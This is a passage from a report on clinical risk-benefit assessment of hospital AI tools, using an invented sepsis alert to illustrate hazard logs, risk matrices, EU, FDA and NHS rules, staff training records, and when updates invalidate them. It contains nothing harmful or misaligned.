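The team should also record the extra work the alert creates. If a nurse spends 10 minutes on each of the 98 false alarms, that adds up to about 16 hours of nursing time per 1,000 admissions.

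### Hazards, including users' mistakes

ISO 14971, the international standard for managing the risks of medical devices, distinguishes between a hazard, the situation in which it can hurt someone, and the resulting harm. The sepsis alert's unreliable score in the first hour is a hazard. The hazardous situation is that a patient has sepsis and the nurse is reassured by a low score. The harm is late treatment and possibly death. Writing out this sequence helps the team see where a safeguard could interrupt it.

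A team can look for hazards under five headings:

- The tool's output is wrong.
- The output is right, but staff misunderstand it.
- Staff follow a wrong output, or stop looking because there is no alarm.
- Staff ignore a correct output.
- The tool stops working, or an update changes its behaviour.

A team made up only of software engineers could easily miss the middle three, which are about users.

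Over-reliance can cancel part of the benefit. The alert misses 2 of the 20 patients with sepsis. Suppose nurses would have noticed both without the alert, but notice only one when they expect an alarm to warn them. Relying on the alert then delays treatment for one patient per 1,000, which offsets a third of the expected benefit.

In England, a clinical safety officer oversees this work and may run hazard workshops, according to NHS England's *What is digital clinical safety assurance?* The nurses who will use the alert should attend, because they know which shortcuts people take on a busy night. Tests of understanding are also useful. If 10 of 40 nurses believe the first-hour score is reliable, the team has good evidence that someone will act on it.

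### Rating severity and likelihood

The team next rates how bad each harm would be and how likely it is. Many hospitals use a table for this. The one below comes from the safety case in the NHS's *Core Information Standard*, which covers the contents of shared patient records.

| Likelihood | Minor | Significant | Considerable | Major | Catastrophic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
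| High | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Medium | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Low | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Very low | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |

Severity depends on the injury and on how many patients it affects. One death counts as major, and several deaths count as catastrophic. The likelihood levels are defined only in words. "Medium" means possible, and "low" means the harm could happen but usually will not.

Ratings of 4 and 5 are unacceptable, so the hospital has to reduce the risk. A 3 is acceptable only when further reduction is impractical. A 2 is tolerable if reducing the risk further would cost more than it is worth, and a 1 needs no action.

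### A hazard log for the sepsis alert

The log below is for a six-month pilot on a few wards, with about 2,000 admissions. Likelihood means the chance that the harm happens to at least one patient during the pilot. The entries are invented for illustration, and the ratings come from the NHS table.

| Hazardous situation | Worst likely harm | Before | Safeguard | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A patient with sepsis has no blood count yet, and the nurse trusts the low score | One death (major) | Medium: 3 | The software hides the score until the blood count is back | Very low: 2 |
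| A patient with sepsis has no alarm, and the nurse skips an observation | One death (major) | Medium: 3 | Nurses keep the usual observation times, and the ward manager checks that they do | Low: 3 |
| A nurse ignores a true alarm after a run of false ones | One death (major) | High: 4 | An unanswered alarm goes to the nurse in charge | Low: 3 |
| A doctor gives antibiotics because of a false alarm | Severe allergic reaction, with recovery (considerable) | Low: 2 | The doctor examines the patient before prescribing | Very low: 2 |
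| The link to the laboratory fails, and the alert stops on every ward | Several deaths (catastrophic) | Low: 4 | The screen shows that the alert is off, and wards use their old checklist | Very low: 3 |

ISO 14971 ranks design changes as the preferred safeguard, followed by protective measures, such as passing on an unanswered alarm, and then information and training. Hiding the score is a design change, so it is a stronger reason to lower the estimated likelihood of harm than training is. The Pakistani doctors who had 20 hours of AI training still did worse when ChatGPT's advice contained errors.

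A safeguard can also create a new hazard. A nurse who sees no score may assume that the software is broken, or that someone decided this patient doesn't need monitoring. So the likelihoods in the last column are guesses until the hospital tests the new screen, ideally in another session with planted errors.

### The remaining risk and the decision

Three of the five hazards are still rated 3, so the team has to explain why it can't reasonably reduce them further. It then compares the total remaining harm with the benefit. Suppose the rule about observations reduces the number of patients harmed by over-reliance from one per 1,000 to one per 4,000. The alert then brings earlier treatment to a net of about 2.75 patients per 1,000 and requires roughly 6 hours of nursing for each of them. If the hospital has such figures, the threshold rule or net benefit is a better guide than the ratings.

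There are three possible decisions:

- **No use.** The harm outweighs the benefit, or an unacceptable risk remains and nobody has a practical safeguard for it.
- **Use with checking.** The benefit is likely but depends on assumptions that the hospital hasn't tested on real patients. Staff check the output, and the hospital limits where they use the tool.
- **Wider use.** Results from the limited use support the assumptions.

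The sepsis alert belongs in the middle group because its benefit depends on a guess that nurses respond in time to half of the useful alarms. The pilot should produce about 36 true alarms. If nurses respond in time to 30 of them, the 95% interval for their response rate runs from 68% to 92%, well above half. But the team should analyse separately the 12 or so patients whose sepsis doctors had not already recognised, because the benefit comes from them. The team should also decide before the pilot what result would justify wider use, since people who have spent six months on a project tend to interpret its results favourably.

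### The main published schemes

Several organisations publish schemes for structured risk-benefit assessment. *DCB Standards vs ISO 14971* (Shahidipour, 2026) compares the international device standard with England's two clinical safety standards. The Coalition for Health AI's *Responsible AI Checklist (RAIC) for Health AI* (2024) is a set of checklists covering a tool from planning to routine use. *When Is It Safe to Introduce an AI System Into Healthcare?* (Allen, Wilkinson and Savulescu) proposes a decision algorithm, which this report calls the Oxford algorithm because all three authors work at the University of Oxford.

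| Scheme | Who fills it in | What they rate | Users' understanding |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | The maker | Likelihood and severity of harm to patients, users and others | Comes in as foreseeable misuse |
| DCB0129 | The maker, with a clinical safety officer | Clinical risk to patients from the product | Comes in if the team lists it as a hazard |
| DCB0160 | The organisation using the product, with a clinical safety officer | Clinical risk to patients in that setting | Comes in through local risks such as user training |
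| Coalition for Health AI | A Reporter collects evidence and a Reviewer judges it | Clinical risk, population impact and a list of good practices | Has its own question, including whether anyone evaluated it |
| Oxford algorithm | Clinicians and hospital administrators | Probability, size and uncertainty of harms and benefits | Lists training and over-reliance, but has no test |

#### ISO 14971 and its machine-learning guidance

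Device makers set their own limits for acceptable risk under ISO 14971, so two makers can follow the standard and accept different risks. Shahidipour points out that makers don't have to show hospitals their risk files, although they must disclose the remaining risks in the instructions, manual or labelling. A hospital may therefore learn that a risk exists without seeing how the maker estimated it.

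In June, ISO (2026) published ISO/TS 24971-2, which gives guidance on applying ISO 14971 to machine learning. According to BSI's *Medical devices guidance on the application of ISO 14971*, the guidance covers problems with training data, bias, explainability, autonomy and changes in performance over time. The draft, ISO's *Medical devices* (2025), had annexes with worked examples of bias and hazards. NSF's *Medical device manufacturers working with machine learning finally have an ISO-level companion* (2026) says the guidance builds on a 2023 American document and adds no new requirements.

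The guidance covers tools such as sepsis alerts but excludes large language models and generative AI. Companies that make note-drafting software therefore have only the general standard to follow, even though the limits of language models are harder to state.

#### DCB0129 and DCB0160

England divides the work between the maker, under DCB0129, and the organisation that uses the product, under DCB0160. This makes sense for AI, because a maker can describe how its alert fails but doesn't know how many nurses a ward has at night. The maker must give the hospital its safety case report, which sets out the hazards, the controls and any safeguards it expects the hospital to provide. The hospital should copy those safeguards into its own log, or each side may assume the other is handling them.

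Both standards cover only risks to patients. The 16 hours of nursing time in the sepsis example would count as a risk only if they delayed someone's care. The standards also don't apply to medical software that runs separately from a health IT system, so they would cover an alert inside the health record but might not cover a standalone image reader.

The current versions of the standards are DCB0129 version 4.2 and DCB0160 version 3.2, both from 2018, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. They predate the widespread use of language models in clinics, and NHS England acknowledges that they do not adequately address the risks of AI. All 11 focus groups it held in 2025 named AI governance as a gap. Participants wanted to keep the standards mandatory but supported lighter requirements for less risky products.

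A public consultation followed, closing on 11 September 2026, according to NHS Digital's *Clinical Risk Management*. NHS England asked whether requirements should depend on a product's risk and whether the guidance should extend to AI. None of the 41 questions was about testing whether users understand a product, though respondents could propose new requirements.

#### The Coalition for Health AI checklists

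The coalition's checklists have four checkpoints: after planning, before a pilot, before full use, and at intervals during use. The Reporter gathers documents from people such as data scientists and nurses. The Reviewer, who can be a hospital executive or an outsider, marks each criterion as met, partly met or not met. This separation is a strength because the people who worked on a tool don't judge their own evidence.

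A licensed clinician also puts the tool in one of four classes of clinical risk, using a table from an international group of device regulators:

| Patient's condition | Treats or diagnoses | Drives management | Informs management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | II | I | I |
| Serious | III | II | I |
| Critical | IV | III | II |

Sepsis is a critical condition, so an alert that only informs nurses would be class II, and one that drives their next step would be class III. If doctors started antibiotics on the alert alone, they would be using it like a class IV tool. The class does not depend on how often the tool is wrong, so it shows how carefully to examine the tool but not whether to use it.

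The team rates population impact in eight areas, including access to care, safety, cost, privacy and trust. For each area, the team records how large the effect is, how many people it reaches and whether it is good or bad. "Trust" here means trust in clinicians or the health system, so the team records a nurse's trust in the alert separately.

The June 2024 version has 56 criteria at the checkpoint before full use, and several concern the clinicians who will use the tool. One is whether the hospital has trained users and evaluated their understanding of the tool's capabilities, limitations and appropriate use. Others cover whether the training, screen design and risk plan address automation bias, and whether the hospital can measure it. This scheme is the most explicit about users of those compared here, but it sets no method or pass mark for evaluating their understanding, so either a five-question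 quiz or a full simulation could satisfy a Reviewer.

The coalition does not expect every organisation to be able to meet all the criteria yet, and it describes the checklist as a way to inform a decision rather than a pass-or-fail test.

#### The Oxford algorithm

Allen and colleagues propose a five-step assessment. Clinicians and administrators check that there is a reasonable scientific case for the tool, look for ways its introduction could fail, and weigh its harms against its benefits. They then choose how closely to supervise it, and consider its cost and whether patients need to consent.

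The assessment places each tool in one of three categories. Minimal-risk tools can go straight into use with monitoring. Moderate-risk and high-risk tools need human oversight and approval from a research ethics committee, and the kind of study they need depends on the category. Allen and colleagues give no numerical cut-offs because they want the method to fit different settings, so the category depends heavily on who carries out the assessment.

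They define the quantities as follows:

risk = probability of harm × severity × uncertainty

expected benefit = probability of benefit × size × uncertainty

uncertainty = 1 ÷ confidence, with confidence between 0 and 1

Dividing by confidence is sensible for harms, because a poorly understood harm then counts for more. But it also makes a poorly understood benefit count for more, which a careful hospital would not want. A benefit with a probability of 0.5 and a size of 4 has an expected benefit of 2.5 if a good trial gives a confidence of 0.8. If the only evidence is the maker's opinion and confidence is 0.2, the expected benefit is 10, so the tool with worse evidence looks four times as beneficial. Multiplying by confidence instead would fix this, giving 1.6 and 0.4. The mistake may do little damage in practice, since Allen and colleagues recommend a round-table discussion and don't calculate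 scores for their own examples.

Some of those examples look optimistic. The scheme rates language models that write discharge summaries as minimal risk, with minimal human oversight, but in the NYU Langone pilot, senior doctors found more inaccuracies in AI-written summaries than in those by doctors. The scheme also rates image analysis as minimal risk, although it lists over-reliance among the dangers, and British breast-screening readers missed many more of the cancers that the AI had not marked.

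Their rule for disagreement also favours adoption. If it is unclear whether the benefits outweigh the risks, the hospital consults a wide range of experts. It rejects the tool if the experts agree that it should, but may still consider the tool if they remain divided. This rule is reasonable for a supervised pilot, where a hospital can learn more and stop, but it would be a poor basis for putting a tool on every ward.

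### Trust scores built from system measurements

*From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes replacing such judgements with measurements of the AI system, using ideas from metrology, the science of measurement. A laboratory calibrates a blood analyser on samples with known values, and the paper argues that hospitals should likewise check an AI system against reference cases, estimate its uncertainty and repeat the check regularly.

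Their design has fixed clinical rules at its core, a language model that looks for conflicts with the patient's record, stronger models for difficult cases and finally a human reviewer. They propose 16 measures, three for each of these layers and four for the whole system. These are some of them:

| Measure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Semantic Consistency Rate | Share of answers that stay the same when someone rewords the input |
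| Escalation Precision | Share of cases passed to a higher level that needed it |
| Calibration Error | Gap between the model's stated confidence and its accuracy |
| Evidence Trail Completeness | Share of outputs whose evidence a reviewer can trace in full |
| Override Rate | Share of outputs that a human reviewer changes |

Nearly all of what Zabolotnii and colleagues measure as "trust" is trustworthiness. A system could score well on every measure of accuracy and consistency even if the nurses ignored it. Calibration Error, for example, compares the model's confidence with its accuracy, but measuring calibrated trust requires comparing the clinician's confidence in the model with that accuracy.

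The override rate measures how often reviewers change a tool's outputs, but it can't show whether they were right to do so. Suppose a tool gets 50 of 1,000 outputs wrong. One reviewer changes those 50, and another changes 50 correct outputs and leaves all the errors. Both have an override rate of 5%. To tell them apart, the hospital needs to know which outputs were wrong. It would still have to ask the reviewers what they understood.

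Zabolotnii and colleagues propose these measures but have not tested them or set acceptable values. They also don't combine the 16 measures into one number, which is wise because an average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a hospital scores tools from 0 to 10 in five areas. A tool that scores 2 for accuracy and 9 in the other four areas averages 7.6, which would rank it above a tool that scores 7 in every area. Requiring a minimum score in each area would prevent this.

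Total scores can also look more precise than they are. In *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be*, Saad, Dias and colleagues used ALTAI, an EU self-assessment list for trustworthy AI, in a project on Parkinson's disease. ALTAI's online tool charts a system's strengths and weaknesses, but they note that the details of its scoring are opaque. They also asked ten of the project's developers and data scientists to rate the importance of each part of the list from 1 to 3, or 0 for "unrelated to the project".

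Saad and colleagues left out ratings of 0, which meant "irrelevant", and multiplied the average of the rest by 10/3 to get a score out of 10. A topic that nine people rated 0 and one rated 3 would therefore score 10. Accuracy and privacy scored near the top, and risk management and general safety scored between 5.0 and 5.8. Scores like these depend on whom the organisers ask, and no clinicians took part. Saad and colleagues present the survey only as a record of one team's priorities.

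### What is wrong with risk tables

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), the best-known critique of severity-by-likelihood tables, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed that these tables can give very different risks the same rating and even rate a smaller risk above a larger one. Decisions based on such a table can be worse than random when the more likely harms tend to be less severe, as is common in hospitals.

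The NHS table has both problems. In the hazard log, checking that nurses keep to their observation times lowers the likelihood of a death from medium to low, but the rating stays at 3. A manager who looks only at the ratings would conclude that the safeguard has no effect.

The table can rank hazards wrongly. Suppose one hazard in a pilot has a 40% chance of killing one patient (medium likelihood, major severity), so it scores 3. Another has a 2% chance of killing two patients (low likelihood, catastrophic severity), so it scores 4. The expected number of deaths is 0.40 for the first and 0.04 for the second, yet the table ranks the second as more urgent. A hospital may reasonably worry more about an accident that kills several people at once, but few people would accept ten times as many expected deaths to avoid one.

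The rating also depends on the period and the number of patients the team has in mind. Take a hazard with a 5% chance of causing a death during the pilot of 2,000 admissions:

| Chance of at least one death | Probability | Likelihood | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per admission | About 1 in 40,000 | Very low | 2 |
| In the pilot | 5% | Low | 3 |
| In 100,000 admissions | 92% | Very high | 5 |

The danger to each patient is the same in all three rows. A team that doesn't write down the time period and number of patients it used can get almost any rating it likes, perhaps without noticing.

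Splitting a hazard into its causes has a similar effect. A 60% chance of a death counts as high probability, so the hazard is rated 4, which is unacceptable. If the team instead lists six independent causes with a 14% chance each, every one counts as low probability and is rated 3, although the overall chance of a death is still about 60%. Adding up the ratings doesn't help because they are only ranks, so two hazards rated 2 can't be treated as equivalent to one rated 4.

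The usual defence is that a rough structured judgement is better than an unstated one. Hospitals have to decide anyway, and Allen and colleagues warn that without clear guidance people will use AI ad hoc, without proper oversight or evaluation. This argument supports the hazard log well, but the ratings less so. Someone who writes down that a nurse might trust a first-hour score will probably think of hiding that score, whatever rating the hazard gets. A misleading rating can hide a disagreement that people would otherwise have discussed.

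A hospital can keep the log and avoid most of these faults. It should write an estimated frequency beside each verbal rating, such as "one death in 40,000 admissions", and use the same period and number of patients throughout. Where it has no data, a range shows the uncertainty better than a single figure. It should rank hazards by expected harm where it can estimate that, and use the table only for the rest.

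### Whether assessors agree and patients benefit

Published support for these checklists is largely expert agreement on what to include. The coalition surveyed its members and kept the considerations that at least half rated "extremely important", plus some that it added after further discussion. *Checklist Approach to Developing and Implementing AI in Clinical Settings* (Owoyemi, 2025) describes a 35-question checklist developed in a similar way. Of 65 recruited panellists, 35 completed the first round, and nearly all of the original 45 questions were considered relevant by at least 80% of those 35. After revisions, every remaining question met the 80% threshold.

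Agreement that a question is relevant doesn't mean that two teams would answer it in the same way. Such agreement is also easy to reach, since few experts would call a question about patient safety irrelevant. Some panellists were more worried about length. One suggested halving the number of questions, and another warned that people tend to gloss over long checklists. That worry applies even more to the coalition's 56 criteria. Owoyemi's checklist covers simulation with users and whether they find the output understandable, but its only question about training is whether the team has prepared it.

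NHS England says its standards have helped to identify and reduce clinical risks over 15 years. This is plausible, and its focus groups wanted to keep the standards. But NHS England publishes the standards itself and gives no comparison with hospitals that didn't follow them, so its claim is weak evidence that patients came to less harm.

A hospital can check agreement among its own assessors by having two teams rate the same hazards separately. Suppose they give the same rating to 14 of 20, or 70%. If each team gave 60% of the hazards a 2, 30% a 3 and 10% a 4, they would agree on 46% by chance alone (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²). A standard measure called Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

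kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The teams' agreement, corrected for chance, is (0.70 − 0.46) ÷ 0.54, or about 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. This is only moderate agreement, and the six hazards on which the teams differ are the ones to discuss before the tool goes live.

The hospital can check whether the log helps patients by comparing it with what happens during the pilot. If staff report ten incidents and the log listed only three of them, the team should change how it looks for hazards before it assesses the next tool. If the log listed nine of them and they still happened, the team should work on the safeguards more than on the log.

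## What must be documented and how long a record stays valid

EU, US and Australian rules and guides call for hospitals to train or inform clinicians who use AI, but none of those described here requires testing whether clinicians understand a particular tool. For most tools today, a sign-in sheet from a training session is probably enough to comply. A hospital that wants records it can use to decide who may use a tool, and until when, has to design them itself.

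### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act has separate duties for providers, who make AI systems, and deployers, who use them at work. A hospital is normally a deployer. From February 2025, Article 4 required both to do their best to ensure a "sufficient level" of AI literacy among staff. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 weakened this duty. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up copy of the Act, shows that organisations must now "take measures to support the development of AI literacy" but don't have to guarantee any specific level for any individual. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, explains that a strict duty did not suit every organisation and particularly burdened smaller ones.

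The amendment changes little about testing. The European Commission's *AI Literacy*, a set of answers from 2025, had already said that the earlier, stricter version created no duty to measure employees' knowledge, and that an internal record of training was enough. It also warned that asking staff to read a tool's instructions would often be insufficient.

The law firm Lewis Silkin (2026) says that under the amended article, organisations should document their training but don't have to certify individuals. In *AI literacy*, Germany's regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, recommends recording the type, content and length of each training measure and who took part, checking whether the training met its aims, and offering refreshers when tools or their uses change.

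The Act sets stricter requirements for high-risk systems:

- **Article 13.** The provider must supply instructions that state the system's capabilities and limitations. These include its expected accuracy, known circumstances that could endanger health and, where appropriate, its performance for particular groups of people.
- **Article 14.** The provider must supply the system in a form that lets the people who oversee it understand its capacities and limitations, stay aware of automation bias and override the output.
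- **Article 26.** The deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the instructions, monitor the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months.

Article 14 requires the maker to make it possible to understand the system, and Article 26 requires the hospital to choose competent people, but neither specifies how to establish competence. The limitations listed in the Article 13 instructions would be a natural basis for a test. A certificate from a general AI course would be weaker evidence, because Article 14 is about the particular system.

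The minimum period for keeping logs is so short that a hospital could delete March's logs in September, before its yearly review. Hospitals should usually keep logs longer, within data protection law.

These three articles do not apply yet, because the amendment postponed them:

| Kind of high-risk system | Start date |
|---|---|
| Systems listed in Annex III, including emergency patient triage | 2 December 2027 |
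| AI in products covered by EU safety laws, including medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

A medical device counts as high-risk if an outside body has to assess it before sale. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this covers the vast majority of AI devices, and only a narrow group that makers can certify themselves may be exempt. Industry groups lobbied to have the AI requirements apply only through the device laws. Legislators refused, but the Commission's proposed revision of those laws would limit how far the Act applies to devices.

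If a system is already on the market or in service when the Act's rules take effect, the rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed. A private hospital that buys an image reader in 2027 could therefore use it for years without being subject to the duties in Article 26.

Under Article 25, an organisation that changes the purpose of a general AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes on the provider's duties. A hospital that set up an ordinary chatbot to rank emergency patients by urgency could therefore have to write the instructions and describe the system's limitations itself.

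### When US software counts as a device

US law exempts some decision-support software from regulation as a medical device, partly on the basis of what clinicians can understand about its advice. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), non-binding guidance that the agency published on 6 January and reissued on 29 January, explains the four conditions for exemption:

1. The software does not analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
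2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they do not rely mainly on the software.

To meet the fourth condition, the FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language who the software is for, what data it needs, and how they developed and tested it. The output should also show when patient data is missing or unexpected. A clinician who used this information would have product knowledge and some help with case recognition.

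The FDA considers that software for critical, time-sensitive decisions cannot meet the fourth condition, because the clinician is unlikely to have time for the review. It therefore treats an alarm for sepsis or stroke as a device. The agency does not intend to regulate software that estimates a patient's risk of future heart problems from smoking, weight, blood pressure and a blood test, but it would regulate the same software if the prediction covered the next 24 hours.

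The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) criticises the FDA's reasoning about urgency. It notes that physicians make urgent decisions all the time, and that the FDA supports its concern about automation bias with a single 2004 article from an aerospace institute. The complaint about the citation is fair, but newer medical experiments, such as the 2023 mammography and pneumonia studies, provide better evidence that wrong advice misleads clinicians. The FDA's rule also depends on the claim that urgency makes this worse, and the evidence for that is weaker because few of those experiments compared hurried doctors with unhurried ones.

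The fourth condition depends on what the maker intends the software to let doctors do, so software can stay exempt even if no doctor at a given hospital ever opens the page that explains its recommendations. The FDA notes that some developers may need usability tests to show that they meet the condition, but nobody has to check a hospital's own staff.

A hospital can test for itself whether clinicians are able to do the review that justified the software's exemption. It can show them one of the software's recommendations and ask what it is based on and which data are missing, since a clinician who can't answer can't do that review.

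The rules for generative AI may still change. Reuter (2026), in *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*, reports that patients, providers and companies sent the FDA hundreds of comments on how to regulate the technology in medical devices.

### Guidance from the Joint Commission and Australia

The Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, published voluntary guidance with the Coalition for Health AI in September 2025, titled *The Responsible Use of AI in Healthcare*. The guidance has seven parts: governance, privacy and transparency, data security, quality monitoring, reporting of safety events, assessment of risk and bias, and education and training. Under the guidance, hospitals should train staff for their roles and make sure they know where to find information about each tool and the hospital's policies. The guidance does not require a test or set a pass mark,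 and it was not an accreditation standard when it was published.

The Australian Commission on Safety and Quality in Health Care's *AI Clinical Use Guide* (2025) advises individual clinicians to check a tool's intended use and the evidence for the tool before using it, and to reconsider using it if the evidence is unsatisfactory. They should use only tools that their organisation has authorised. They should review every output, ideally during the visit or as the visit ends. Afterwards, they should report problems, watch for changes in the tool and label records that AI helped to create.

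The Australian guide holds clinicians accountable for all AI outputs that inform a decision or a record. It also warns that updates may not be obvious and that a tool can gain new functions without notice. For example, note-drafting software might start to recommend tests, which would make it a medical device. These points are hard to reconcile, because a doctor cannot fairly be held accountable for a change that nobody announced. The hospital is better able to find out, because its contract can require the maker to report changes.

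### Four kinds of record

Hospitals can document a clinician's preparation in four ways, and each proves something different.

| Record | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attendance | The clinician was present or opened the course | Whether they learned anything |
| Signed statement | The clinician received the information and accepted the conditions | Whether they read or understood it |
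| Test result | The clinician could answer these questions on that day | Whether they would use the knowledge at work |
| Observed performance | What the clinician did with right and wrong advice in these cases | Whether they do the same when nobody is watching |

Attendance records are the easiest to keep and to overrate. Every doctor in the first Pakistani trial could have shown an attendance record, yet those who received faulty advice still did worse.

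A signed statement is useful for simple rules, such as "do not use this alert for children", because it shows that the hospital set the rule and told the clinician about it. Signing "I understand the limitations of this tool" is much less useful, because people who have misunderstood the limitations will sign it too.

The four records can give very different impressions of the same ward. Suppose 40 nurses are about to start using a sepsis alert. All 40 (100%) attend the training and sign the statement, and 34 (85%) answer all six must-pass questions correctly at the first attempt. In a practice session, each nurse meets a patient who has clear signs of sepsis but a low score, and 22 nurses (55%) act on the signs.

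The lowest figure is the most relevant to patients, but it is the most expensive to obtain and the least precise. With 22 successes out of 40, its 95% interval runs from 40% to 69%. It is weak evidence about any one nurse, because each nurse met only one such patient. A sensible hospital would use the test result to decide whether a nurse needs more teaching, and the observed performance to decide whether the ward needs more safeguards.

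### The fields of a useful record

A useful record connects the test to the decision about the tool. The invented example below uses the same 40 nurses and could fit on one page.

| Field | Example |
|---|---|
| Tool and version | Sepsis alert, version 2.3, with a cut-off score of 20 |
| Intended use | A nurse examines an adult patient within 30 minutes of an alarm. Staff do not use the alert to rule out sepsis |
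| Test and score | Six must-pass questions: 34 of 40 nurses passed at the first attempt and 6 after more teaching |
| Reliance on right advice | Nurses responded to 108 of 120 true alarms in the practice session |
| Reliance on wrong advice | A falsely low score reassured 18 of 40 nurses |
| Risk-benefit judgement | Likely benefit, if nurses respond in time to at least half of the useful alarms. Use with checking |
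| Conditions of use | Adult wards only, for six months. Nurses keep their usual observation times |
| Signatories | The person who ran the test, the head nurse, and the executive who accepts the remaining risk |
| Review date | 1 July 2027, or earlier if the version, cut-off, patients or task change |

The version field should include the tool's settings as well as its version number. Epic's sepsis model needed very different cut-offs at different health systems, so "version 2" alone would not identify what the nurses had learned to use. For a language model, the field should name the product, the underlying model and any standing instructions from the hospital, since each can change the answers.

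Counts are better than percentages because "responded to 90% of true alarms" could mean 9 of 10 or 108 of 120, and the second is much stronger evidence. The hospital should also keep the questions and practice cases with the record. Otherwise nobody can tell later whether a nurse with full marks knew about the missing blood count or only what AI stands for.

A record should include both reliance fields, how often clinicians reject the tool's wrong advice and how often they accept its right advice, because clinicians who have only become more suspicious will reject more of both.

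The conditions of use should follow from the results. In the example, 18 nurses trusted a low score over clear signs of sepsis, so the hospital keeps the usual observation times as a safeguard. It can list the individual hazards in its hazard log and refer to them in the record. If the results were good enough for the hospital to drop a safeguard, the record should include the result that justified this.

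The signatures should show who accepted which responsibility. The tester confirms the results, the head nurse confirms that the ward can meet the conditions, and the executive accepts the remaining risk. Individual nurses do not need to sign this page. The hospital can keep their scores in a separate file that fewer people can open.

### What makes a record lapse

A record describes particular people who used one version of a tool for one task on certain patients. If any of these changes, part of the record may no longer be true, though the hospital rarely has to repeat all the testing.

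| Change | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| An update that could alter the tool's output | Run old cases through the new version, then test staff on the cases that changed |
| A new cut-off or screen | Questions about the alert's accuracy, and a short practice session |
| A new kind of patient | A silent run on those patients, and the questions about limits |
| A new task | The whole assessment |
| New staff, or staff returning from long leave | The test, for those people |
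| Signs that unaided skill has declined | A test of the task without the tool |

#### Updates

An update can make a tool more accurate and its users less so. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues showed this in 2019 in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. People in their experiment learned through practice when to accept an AI system's advice on a simple task. An update then made the system more accurate overall but introduced errors in cases where users had learned to trust it, and the combined performance of people and AI got worse. The researchers proposed measuring how far an update preserves what users have learned:

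compatibility = cases both versions get right ÷ cases the old version got right

Suppose the old version of a tool is right in 900 of 1,000 cases. The new version is right in 930, because it corrects 75 of the old errors and makes 45 new ones. Compatibility is 855 ÷ 900, or 95%, which sounds high. But suppose a doctor has learned to catch 80% of the old version's errors and none of the new ones:

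| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar errors | 100 | 25 |
| New errors | 0 | 45 |
| Errors the doctor catches | 80 | 20 |
| Errors that reach patients | 20 | 50 |

The tool makes 30 fewer errors, but 30 more reach patients. This example is pessimistic, because a doctor would probably catch some of the new errors through ordinary clinical skill. If the doctor caught two-thirds of them, only 20 errors would reach patients, the same number as before. A doctor who had never learned to catch any errors would benefit from the better version.

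Bansal and colleagues also retrained models on three real prediction tasks, including predicting deaths in hospital, and found that ordinary retraining did not produce compatible updates. To reduce this problem in language models, Echterhoff and colleagues, in *MUSCLE* (2024), trained updated models to avoid errors on questions the old version had answered correctly, and cut such errors by up to 40%. Such training would help, but a hospital can't assume that its supplier does anything similar.

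None of this work followed clinicians through a real update, and studies that do so are hard to find. Bansal and colleagues' experiment used a simple artificial task, so it shows that the effect can happen but doesn't measure how large it would be on a ward. Most of the error patterns that Stringham and colleagues found in GPT-3.5 no longer stood out in GPT-4o, which suggests that lessons about an older model's errors go out of date.

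A hospital that keeps the cases from its silent run can check compatibility with little extra work by running them through the new version and looking for any that have changed from right to wrong. If none of 300 previously correct cases has changed, the true rate of new errors in such cases is probably below 1% (at 95% confidence). If several have changed and share a pattern, the next staff test should include it. A language model's answers can vary from run to run, so each case needs several runs on each version to distinguish this variation from the effect of an update.

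Not every update requires new training. If a security patch leaves all 300 answers unchanged, there is no reason to retrain 40 nurses. But the hospital should decide this from its own results where it can, since the maker may call a change minor because it affects few patients, and those patients could all be on one ward.

#### Changes that the FDA approves in advance

The FDA can authorise some updates before the maker makes them. The maker submits a predetermined change control plan, which describes the planned changes, how the maker will develop and test them, and their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, provided it follows the plan. Congress gave the agency this power in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI in December 2024.

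The plans let a maker correct a known weakness without waiting months for a new review. But after an update, what staff know about the device's errors may be out of date even though its authorisation is still valid. A hospital that retested people only after a new FDA decision would miss these changes. The same can happen with changes outside a plan, such as the improved lesion detector in the FDA's human factors example.

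Hospitals can use the plans to prepare for retests. The FDA's guidance recommends that makers state in the labelling that a device has such a plan and what has changed. In the EU, Article 13 will require providers to list in the instructions any changes they determined in advance. A hospital that knows a maker intends to retrain its image reader next year can save a set of cases now and book time for a short retest.

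Changes to software with no such plan are harder to track, and the company behind an online language model may change it at any time. A hospital can ask for a contract that requires notice of changes, and can run a fixed set of cases every month to check whether the answers have changed.

#### New patients and new tasks

A record can lapse even when the software stays the same. If a nurse moves to a ward where sepsis is more common, a larger share of the alarms will be true than she expects, even though her test result was correct. She needs to be told the new share but does not need another course.

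If the hospital has never run the tool on a group of patients, such as children, the record should exclude that group until a silent run has covered it.

When the software takes on a new task, most of the record becomes irrelevant. A doctor's proven ability to find errors in drafted notes doesn't show that she can judge treatment advice from the same software. If an update adds such advice, the hospital should switch that function off, where possible, until it has assessed the function separately.

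#### Loss of skill and the review date

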